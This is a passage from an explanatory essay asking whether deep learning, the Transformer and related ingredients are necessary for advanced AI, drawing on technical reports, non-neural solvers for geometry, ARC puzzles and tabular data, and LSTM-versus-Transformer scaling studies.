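The evidence on RL is better for Anthropic, whose summary mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". The summary doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or AI models. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it could use them as ordinary training text without turning the ratings into rewards. The evidence for OpenAI is second-hand. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report on GPT-6.2, states that OpenAI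 trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

AIAL doesn't list a summary for Google's Gemini 4 as either found or missing. Google may still have disclosed something about the model, since AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticizes Google for filing a single document for a whole family of models, even where it trained them quite differently.

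Both summaries confirm that web text is still used on a very large scale, but they don't give its share of the training data. OpenAI also generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and worked with experienced professionals to create examples of their work. A model whose listed sources include Common Crawl could still get most of its useful training from data like this.

Much more is known about the architecture of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven that ranked highly on the Artificial Analysis index on 22 September 2026. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the three Qwen models among the eleven.

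Full attention covers all earlier tokens, sliding-window attention covers only the recent ones, and sparse attention covers a selection of the earlier tokens. Compressed attention stores earlier text in a shorter form. The recurrent layers are related to the LSTM.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 60 sliding-window attention, 10 full attention |
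| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (8 to 16 billion) | Compressed sparse attention with sliding windows |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion (23 billion) | Full attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 34 recurrent, 11 sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Sparse attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion (6 billion) | 3 recurrent for each sparse attention layer |
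| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Two kinds of compressed attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 3 recurrent for each full attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | 3 recurrent for each full attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 3 recurrent for each compressed attention layer |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | 3 full attention, 57 sparse attention |

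Five of the eleven models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, and in each of the five about three quarters of these layers are recurrent. As Tan and colleagues point out, all eleven keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens. All eleven therefore use some form of attention, but not all use it in every layer. If "Transformer" means the 2017 design, in which attention replaced recurrence entirely, nearly half of these models have departed from it.

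Their developers are less open about data. Published token counts range from 20 trillion for K2-Horizon to 45 trillion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but they don't show what text was used. AIAL gave DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ for transparency, lower than GPT-6 Astra's C+, even though only DeepSeek's weights are publicly available. Several of the eleven models have a "max" or "xhigh" reasoning setting, which suggests that their developers trained them to reason at length. RL is the usual way to do that, but the setting alone doesn't prove they used it.

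### Do technical reports show which choices mattered?

Open-weight models often come with technical reports, which should help explain what made the models work. Türkoğlu checked how often developers test the design choices they present as new. The sample was 40 reports from 2020 to 2026, drawn at random from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of model code. The sampled reports contained 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new.

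| Evidence for the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| A comparison with and without the new part, with model size, data and tokens held fixed | 19 (26%) |
| A comparison in which other things changed as well | 20 (27%) |
| No comparison | 34 (47%) |

Twelve of the reports made no such claim. Of the other 28, eleven gave a controlled test for at least one claim, and four of those did so for every claim. The LongCat-Flash report made nine claims and gave no controlled test for any. Without it, the share of claims with a controlled test would be 30%, so it isn't responsible for the overall result.

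Even the controlled comparisons usually don't measure how much scores vary by chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with different scores, so a small gain means little unless it exceeds that variation. Only four of the 40 reports mention more than one run or give a spread across runs, and all four date from before 2024. In 22 reports, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere, so part of an apparent lead could come from differences in testing.

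In this study, two language models read every report and classified its claims, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that each quotation appeared in the text. No person has yet checked the results. The first two models agreed on 12 of the 19 claims classified as controlled, and the third decided the other seven. If all seven were wrong, the controlled share would fall to 16%. The percentages are uncertain, but unless the models overlooked many experiments, most claims were not properly tested.

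The sample also includes older and smaller models, such as ELECTRA, that aren't at the frontier. It leaves out 80 architectures in the library whose documentation links to no paper, and their developers may well have published even less.

For the four ingredients, it matters more that the study looked at parts developers presented as new, since in 2026 nobody presents deep learning or web text as new. Developers have even less reason to test the parts they inherit. The report on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, names two variants of attention as the model's main features and credits earlier papers for both, but it doesn't compare the model with and without either. Few developers would pay to train a large model without attention just to confirm that attention helps.

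Türkoğlu also cites an experiment by Narang and colleagues (2021), who tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared implementation and found that most didn't improve performance there. A later group got the same result with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A successful model can evidently include changes that contribute nothing. This is more plausible for a minor adjustment inside a layer than for 30 trillion tokens of text, so the finding is stronger evidence against small design choices than against whole ingredients. Still, finding a part in a good model is no substitute for testing whether that part helps.

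### How much does common use prove?

Suppose that all ten leading developers use some ingredient. If it were necessary, that would be certain to happen. If it weren't, it could still happen, and the strength of the evidence depends on how likely that is:

strength = P(all ten use it | necessary) / P(all ten use it | not necessary)

Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of adopting an ingredient that is useful but unnecessary, a figure invented for illustration. If the ten choose independently, the chance that all of them adopt it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Unanimous adoption is then 9.3 times as likely if the ingredient is necessary as it is if the ingredient is only useful, which should raise someone's confidence that it is necessary from 50% to about 90%. If one developer chooses and the other nine copy, the chance is 80% and the ratio is 1.25, which raises that confidence only to 56%,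 the same as if the first developer were the only example.

AI developers copy each other a lot. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek developed, and GLM-5.3-Flash combines it with a recurrent layer from Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Cursor and Cognition, two American companies with competing programming tools, both built models in 2026 by applying more RL to versions of Kimi K2.

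Many model architectures also share code. Türkoğlu examined three core blocks of each architecture in the Hugging Face library: attention, the feed-forward network, and the layer that joins them. Of the 48 architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of these blocks from another model, compared with 1 in 12 in 2022. Some of the increase reflects only a change in how engineers write the code, because around 2024 the library began to write new models as edits of old ones. Meta's Llama was the most common source, and 47 architectures used its blocks over the whole period. Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's in just four lines, apart from an optional setting that is off by default.

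Human feedback can also influence a model indirectly, through training on another model's answers. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a new model rather than a modification of an earlier one, but earlier GPT models wrote some of its training text. A crawl of the recent web also picks up answers that people have pasted from chatbots, so even a laboratory that used no human feedback itself would find it hard to keep out its effects.

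Shared hardware pushes developers toward similar designs, and Tan and colleagues credit attention with making highly parallel training possible. A recurrent design that learned more from each token might still lose to attention if it left the chips idle half the time. In that case, the common use of attention would be stronger evidence about the chips of the 2020s than about what intelligence requires.

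The risk of a failed run also discourages developers from trying new designs. Suppose a developer can afford one large run, and a new design has a 70% chance of saving a fifth of the compute and a 30% chance of ruining the run. The expected saving is 14% of the run and the expected loss is 30%, so a sensible developer stays with the known design even though the new one would probably have been better. Small trial runs reduce this risk but don't remove it, because some problems appear only at full scale.

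Common use doesn't prove that a feature is essential, as one recent case shows. Tan and colleagues classified 58 model releases by how they handle earlier text. All six from 2022 and 2023 relied on a single kind of attention or memory, but 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 mixed different kinds, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026. (These counts include models that combine two sorts of attention with no recurrence.) The researchers picked the releases by hand, so the exact shares don't mean much, but relying on a single kind plainly wasn't essential to a good language model.

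The same inference would also add mixture of experts to the list of ingredients. Ten of the eleven open-weight models in the table above use this method, which makes it about as common as anything usually called essential, but Qwen3.8-27B is in the same group and does not use it.

### What would be stronger evidence?

The most direct test is an ablation that holds model size and data fixed. The report on OLMoE, an open model from 2024, shows that developers can run such tests on their own choices. It includes a controlled comparison for each of its four claims about architecture or training. In one, the team varied the number of experts and adjusted their size to keep the total number of parameters the same.

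A developer could run such a test without going to full scale, by training one version with the ingredient and one without it at 1/1,000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of the compute planned for the final model. Together, the eight runs would use just under a tenth of the final model's compute, and they would show whether the gap between the versions grows or shrinks with scale. Repeating the smallest pair a few times would add almost nothing to the total and would show roughly how much results vary by chance. Going from 1/30 to full size would still require extrapolation, but over a much shorter range than the five orders of magnitude behind the estimate for LSTMs.

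MiniMax first built models that mixed recurrent layers with full attention, then went back to full attention throughout, and now uses mostly sparse attention. Alibaba's Qwen team started with full attention and moved to recurrent hybrids. MiniMax's return to full attention is better evidence of a problem with its early hybrids than the fact that other laboratories never tried one, but Qwen's move suggests that the problem doesn't rule out hybrids. Both companies also changed their data and model sizes over the same period, so neither case isolates the effect of the architecture.

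An ingredient would look necessary in the practical sense only if several well-funded, independent teams seriously tried to do without it and failed. Laboratories seldom publicize such failures because they have little to gain from announcing that an expensive training run failed.

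## Can advanced AI be built without deep learning?

Deep Blue and Pluribus worked without deep learning, but they played games with fixed rules, and few people would now call either one advanced AI. Tasks that seem to demand insight or general reasoning provide a better argument for "yes". In 2025, a program with no neural network solved 28 of a standard set of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Brute-force search won the first contest on ARC, a set of puzzles designed to measure intelligence. On ordinary tables of data, such as a bank's loan records, a method from around 2000 called boosted decision trees still outperformed neural networks in 2022.

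### Olympiad geometry

A symbolic deduction engine starts with the facts given in a problem and applies rules to them until no new facts appear. One rule might be that if M is the midpoint of AB, then AM = MB. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that includes such an engine. Half of the engine applies geometric rules like this one. The other half does algebra, because olympiad proofs often involve long chains of equal angles and ratios. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it can get b = d by adding the equations and cancelling terms. It does this for all the known equalities at once, and the geometric rules are then applied to the new ones. The two halves alternate until neither produces any new facts, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

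The engine can't add a new point to the diagram. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, makes this easy. BD = DC, and both halves of the triangle share the side AD, so the halves are congruent and the angles match. D is an auxiliary construction, something that doesn't appear in the problem but helps with the proof. There are infinitely many points one could add, and a hard problem may need several.

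AlphaGeometry's language model generates these constructions. It is a Transformer with 151 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, and was trained without human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts behind it. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. This produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such constructions. To solve a new problem, the model generates a point, the engine runs again, and the cycle repeats. The search keeps up to 512 partial attempts at a time.

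The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and 25 with the language model, so at this stage the neural network seemed close to essential. An average gold medallist would solve 25.9, but this is only a rough comparison because the figure converts partial marks into fractions of a problem.

The first challenge to that view was Wu's method, published in 1978 and named after the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün. It replaces the diagram with coordinates. If a parallelogram has corners at (0, 0), (b, 0), (b + c, h) and (c, h), both diagonals have their midpoint at ((b + c)/2, h/2), so they bisect each other. This proof doesn't require anyone to think of an extra point. For harder theorems, Wu's method turns the given facts into polynomial equations and eliminates one unknown at a time. If the conclusion reduces to zero, the theorem is true, apart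 from degenerate cases such as a triangle with no area.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved only 10 of the problems, even with up to 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and solved 15, all but one of them within five seconds. Two of the 15 were problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine brought the total to 21. The original comparison had underestimated an old method, which is easy to do when no team is working on the baseline.

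Wu's method has limits. In these tests it either finished quickly or ran out of memory. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) also write in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* that the method's purely algebraic proofs are of little interest to human readers.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced the language model with HAGeo, a program that calculates where everything in the diagram lies and looks for coincidences. If three lines meet at one point, or the midpoint of a segment falls on a circle, that point is probably worth adding. HAGeo picks from these candidates at random over six rounds, runs a deduction engine, and starts again if it finds no proof, up to 4,096 times. It solved 28 problems on a 64-core machine without a graphics processor.

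| Method | Neural network | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, as rerun by Sinha and colleagues | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25, or 24 without a proof that Duan and colleagues found to be wrong |
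| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

The most surprising result in the table is that guessing points at random does as well as using a trained network. This doesn't by itself show that the network contributed little that was hard to replace, because Duan and colleagues compared whole systems. Their engine was about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and, unlike AlphaGeometry's, could reason about two differently named points that turn out to be the same. A cleaner test would have connected AlphaGeometry's language model to the new engine and compared its suggestions with random ones.

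The 30 problems are also relatively easy. Duan and colleagues collected 409 more, rated for difficulty by users of a mathematics platform. With 8,192 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 92.5% of the easiest group but only 7 of 43 in the second-hardest and 2 of 22 in the hardest. AlphaGeometry solved 43% overall, compared with HAGeo's 70%, but it ran with 16 partial attempts instead of its usual 512 so that the search would fit on the same machine.

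The best neural systems have since done better than non-neural ones on the original 30 problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry solved all 30, and 42 of the 50 in a larger set covering every IMO geometry question from 2000 to 2024. Its symbolic engine alone solved only 16 of the 50. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), a more recent solver, also has a fine-tuned language model propose constructions. So deep learning isn't necessary for gold-medal performance on the original 30, but it remains open whether much harder problems require it.

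### Brute force on ARC-AGI

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

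Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), he wrote 42 functions for transforming images, with 142 variants in all. One function erases a colour and has a variant for each of the ten colours. His program tried chains of up to four functions to find one that turned the example inputs into the example outputs, then applied that chain to the test grid.

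There are 142^4, or about 407 million, chains of four. A computer that tested a million per second would finish in about seven minutes. Chains of eight would take the same computer more than 5,000 years. Shortcuts reduce these numbers, but the growth is still exponential, so brute force does well only on puzzles with short solutions in the language its author wrote.

Neural networks did far worse in that contest. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% and GPT-3 scored 0% on a public set of puzzles. All the 2020 entries combined would have solved 49% of the private set. As late as 2024, the best single brute-force entry reached 40%, roughly level with a program by Ryan Greenblatt that had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle.

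The leading entries of 2024 got ahead by training at test time, which meant fine-tuning a language model on the examples in each new puzzle before asking it for an answer. The winning team scored 53.5% with this method. These systems still relied on a neural network, but they updated its weights for each puzzle.

In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules or steps, partly to defeat brute force. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, found that Wind's program fell from 17.0% on the old puzzles to 1.6% on the new ones, while the neural winner of 2024 fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. The drop is therefore not strong evidence against program search in particular, especially since the researchers treat anything below 5% as noise.

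The difference appeared later, when a neural system with test-time training won the 2025 contest with 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, had scored 77.1%, a result that ARC Prize had verified.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the ratio of the human move count to the player's, squared, so a program that needs five times as many moves as a person gets 4%. Thinking doesn't count as a move, so a program can search ahead, but it has to learn the rules first.

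Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested models without a harness at the benchmark's release, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A harness from outside researchers raised the same model's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but made no difference in another. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

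Brute force was therefore a good way to solve some ARC puzzles in 2020, and deep learning wasn't necessary to score 40% on the first version. This doesn't show that brute force could reach the scores of 2026.

### Tables of data

A decision tree makes predictions by asking yes-or-no questions about the columns of a table, such as whether a borrower earns more than £30,000 a year. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence and trains each one to correct the errors of those before it:

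F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν h_m(x)

Here F_m is the prediction after m trees, h_m is the newest tree, and ν is a small number that limits each tree's influence. Suppose a house sold for £400,000 and the current prediction is £300,000. The next tree might place it in a group of houses that sold for an average of £80,000 more than predicted. With ν at 0.1, the prediction rises by £8,000, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining error. The method has no layers of learned features and runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

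*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 rows. The tree-based models performed better, even after the researchers had tuned the networks. One reason is that real tables often contain useless columns, which affect trees less. Another is that the right answer may change abruptly at a threshold, such as the edge of a tax band, while networks tend to learn smooth functions.

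The gap has narrowed since then. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it predicts the missing answers without further training, and it beat tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Results were more mixed on *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets. Boosted trees remained strong, ordinary networks caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and averaged several of them, and pretrained models did especially well on the smaller tables.

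Tree-based models may no longer outperform neural networks on tabular data, but their performance is still close enough that a bank could run a good credit model without deep learning. The argument that deep learning isn't necessary depends only on good models like this being possible without it.

### Why these methods haven't spread

In all of these cases, people had done much of the work before the program started. Geometry has a small set of objects and rules that people wrote down over centuries. Wind supplied the functions for ARC. For the loan table, somebody had already chosen income and existing debt as columns.

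Translating a problem into the program's language can also be hard. HAGeo proves theorems without a neural network, but Duan and colleagues used one, GPT-4o, to translate olympiad problems for it. Fewer than 20% of the problems were translated automatically and passed a numerical check, and people corrected many of the others by hand. Some problems can't be translated at all. AlphaGeometry's language could express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, even after Trinh and colleagues excluded combinatorial ones.

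A program can also check answers to these tasks quickly. HAGeo's engine takes 1.75 seconds on average to work through a problem, and comparing two small grids takes almost no time. For tables, a developer can test predictions on rows whose outcomes are already known. A program can therefore make thousands of bad guesses and lose very little time. No such check exists for whether a summary is fair or a letter of condolence is tactful, so a program that searched through possible letters would have no test for when to stop.

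Trinh and colleagues list what their approach would need in another branch of mathematics: a formal version of its objects and definitions, a way to generate random starting facts, an engine that can reason about them, and a way to trace conclusions back to their premises. They expect this to be difficult even for combinatorics. Nobody has a complete set of definitions for everyday language.

Images pose a different problem because each raw number means very little on its own. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a cat in the photograph moves ten pixels to the left, a large share of them change, but the correct label is still "cat". A boosted tree that tests whether pixel 4,071 is bright will learn almost nothing useful from that test.

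Before 2012, engineers dealt with this by designing features, which are measurements that stay informative when the raw numbers change. A common one counts how many edges in a small patch run in each direction. The program learned how much weight to give each measurement, but people had decided what to measure. A deep network also learns what to measure. Its first layer may start with random filters, each of which multiplies neighbouring pixels by a few weights and adds up the results. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 responds to the change in brightness at an edge, and if that would help, gradient descent can move the weights towards those values. Later layers combine edges into textures, and textures into parts of objects, in whatever way reduces the error.

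This accounts for much of AlexNet's lead over the hand-designed systems in the 2012 ImageNet contest. It also explains why tables are an exception, since their columns are features that people have already built by hand. HAGeo shows that a well-chosen feature, such as "this midpoint lies on a circle", can still rival a learned one where experts understand the subject completely, but in language, experts can't write down most of what they know.

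### Do neural networks need symbolic parts?

The best-known critics of deep learning don't propose abandoning it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that it needed to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence, including manipulating symbols by explicit rules. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones in training. Every even number ends in 0, so the network gets odd numbers wrong, whereas the rule "output whatever comes in" works for any number. Training on more varied numbers would fix this, but Marcus argues that people grasp the general rule without seeing every kind of case.

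Chollet's version concerns new problems. He and his colleagues argued in 2024 that a network with fixed weights mostly relates a new situation to the ones in its training data, and so can't handle a truly new task. He wanted networks to guide a search through programs, because a network can narrow the 407 million chains to a few worth trying. He and his colleagues predicted that every frontier system would adopt program synthesis or something close to it within one to two years. Some companies are now pursuing it as an alternative.

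*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that predicting tokens can't produce general intelligence at any scale. The paper asserts this more than it tests it, but it does cite Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore several lines of reasoning and back out of bad ones. This method raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. The network had most of the required ability, but it needed a hand-written search procedure to use it.

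The usual reply is that current systems can write and run such procedures themselves, as coding tools such as Claude Code routinely do. To count the letters in a document, for example, a model can write a short Python script, and the interpreter will follow its rules exactly. Methods also tend to move from the harness into the model. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later trained o1 to use it without being prompted to.

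Both sides can claim this as a victory. A language model that uses an interpreter is a hybrid of the sort Marcus recommended, since the interpreter is symbolic and written by people. But the model writes the program for each new task, a job for which Wind had to write 42 functions by hand. The two sides still disagree about whether designers must build symbolic reasoning into a system or can leave the system to use symbolic tools on its own. Recent results favour the second approach but don't settle the matter, because a model's developer may run code that ARC Prize can't see, and ARC Prize then can't tell from the score how much of the work the network did.

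Chollet's argument about new tasks has also become harder to test. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models have been trained extensively on puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 may therefore partly reflect practice. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to rule this out. The jump from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the foundation's view in April that efficient adaptation was still far off, unless developers have trained their models for that benchmark too.

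None of this directly shows whether deep learning is necessary. Deep learning is insufficient for a task if networks can't do it without help from something else, and unnecessary if something else can do it without networks. GPT-4 and o1 solved none of the 30 geometry problems by themselves, while HAGeo solved 28 with no network, so deep learning at the time was both insufficient and unnecessary for that set. For writing, conversation and general programming, even if Marcus and Chollet are completely right, their arguments show only that deep learning is insufficient, because the systems they favour still contain a neural network.

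## Is the Transformer architecture necessary?

Researchers at Google built the Transformer in 2017 for machine translation. The best translation systems of the time were recurrent networks with some attention added, and the Transformer kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. This let it process every position of a training text at the same time. The claim that AI needs the Transformer could therefore mean that it needs a network without recurrence, attention, or parallel training. Later models have some of these features without the others, and the evidence is different for each.

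### Attention and recurrence

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder and the value like the folder's contents. At position t, the layer compares the current query q_t with the key of every token so far and outputs a weighted average of their values:

y_t = Σ_{i=1..t} w_i v_i, with w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_{j=1..t} exp(q_t · k_j)

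The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a high score when the query and key match. If three earlier tokens score 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the output is almost entirely the first token's value. The formula doesn't penalize distance, so if a password appears on page 1, a query on page 50 can still match its key.

The drawback is that the layer has to compare every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and a text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion, so the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the length of the text. The model also has to store the keys and values of the whole text while it writes. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that storing them takes 512 MiB of memory for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and a text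 of about 32,000 tokens, or 128 MiB if several queries share each key and value.

An LSTM stores no old tokens. It carries a memory c of fixed size and updates it once per token:

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here g_t is new content, i_t controls how much of it enters the memory, and f_t, the forget gate, controls how much of the old memory stays. With f_t at 0.99, 37% of an item remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The network can learn to hold f_t at 1 for important items, but it has to set f_t before processing the later text that determines which items are needed.

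The LSTM calculates f_t, i_t and g_t partly from its own output at the previous token, so it can't begin token 500 until it has finished token 499. It therefore needs 8,192 sequential steps to process a training text of 8,192 tokens, while a 32-layer Transformer needs only 32 sequential steps, because the whole text is already known in training and each layer can process all the positions at once.

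An LSTM can make up for some of this by processing many texts in parallel. But suppose a developer has 4,000 chips, and each update of the weights uses 4 million tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens. That is about 490 texts, or eight chips per text. Those chips can share the arithmetic for each token, but then they have to exchange results 8,192 times per text. Adding more texts to each update would help, but beyond some point larger updates improve the model little more than smaller ones do.

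### How large was the gap?

Gundlach and colleagues, whose study came out in November 2025 and who later revised it, made the most direct measurement. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and a separate search for the best learning rate for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each amount of compute:

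L − 1.9 = A/C^α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gained more from each increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. These are weak models. Even at a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 1.2%.

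Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gap of about 77 times, compared with 20 to 60 times in earlier estimates for that period cited by Gundlach and colleagues. At 2023 budgets, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gap between the LSTM and an early Transformer reaches 352 times. They estimate that language-model training became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and this gap is the largest part of that gain. Its share is 72% (ln 352 / ln 3,360), calculated with logarithms because gains multiply.

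The newer parts of the Transformer don't explain the difference in slope. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four of them with older versions, including the activation function and the way the network encodes positions, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs in speech models too.

The 3.6-year delay for a factor of 352 assumes that compute grows fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the delay is 4.2 years. The delay would also get longer over time, because matching a Transformer trained with compute C takes an LSTM an amount of compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. By the delay formula in the opening section, this adds nearly five months to the delay each year.

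The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, but an error in it would have a proportionally smaller effect on the delay. If the true factor were 35, the delay would be 2.2 years, and if it were 3,520, the delay would be 5.1 years.

The LSTM may also have been poorly configured. It had only one layer. Two layers did worse at every size the researchers tested, but the best depth for 20 million parameters may not be the best for 20 billion. The LSTM also learned from stretches of 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer learned from 128. Settings like these matter a great deal. In one of the study's own checks, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in a well-known 2017 study, and 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement equals the gain from roughly eight times as much compute. A few more improvements like this would close much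 of the gap at small scale, but closing it at large scale would require changing the slope of the LSTM's curve.

Other features of the experiment favour the LSTM. The texts were only 128 tokens long, so the Transformer's ability to recall distant text barely affected the result. The experiment measured FLOP, so the Transformer's more efficient use of chips didn't count either. If the LSTM's step-by-step training used chips a tenth as efficiently as the Transformer's training, a 352-fold gap in FLOP would become a 3,520-fold gap in chip time.

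### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

Some of the progress with Transformers came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Later work traced the error in the 2020 advice to the small models used in the experiments, parameters the researchers hadn't counted, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

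Under the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give for both rules, Kaplan's rule would spend 10^23 FLOP on a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule would spend the same budget on about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. A model trained by the Chinchilla rule could match the loss of the Kaplan-style model with about a seventh of the compute. At the smaller budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the saving is a factor of 3.7, and forgoing it is equivalent to a delay of about ten months.

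This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, which nobody has established for most models. GPT-3's proportions were between the two. The correction also doesn't depend on attention. Researchers could have made and corrected the same mistake with LSTMs, so the 3.7 shouldn't be attributed to the Transformer.

### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

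Since 2017 researchers have designed recurrent layers without the LSTM's bottleneck. One way to do this is to remove the exponential and its accompanying division from the attention formula. The output is then the sum of v_i (k_i · q_t) over all the tokens so far. This equals S_t q_t, where S_t is a table of numbers, the sum of the products v_i k_i^T for those tokens. (The T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row makes a table.) The layer can therefore add each token's product to S and discard the token.

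Simply adding everything up makes a poor memory, because old and new entries pile on top of each other. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Olmo Hybrid and in a slightly different form in some Qwen models, can erase:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − 2β_t k_t k_t^T) + v_t k_t^T

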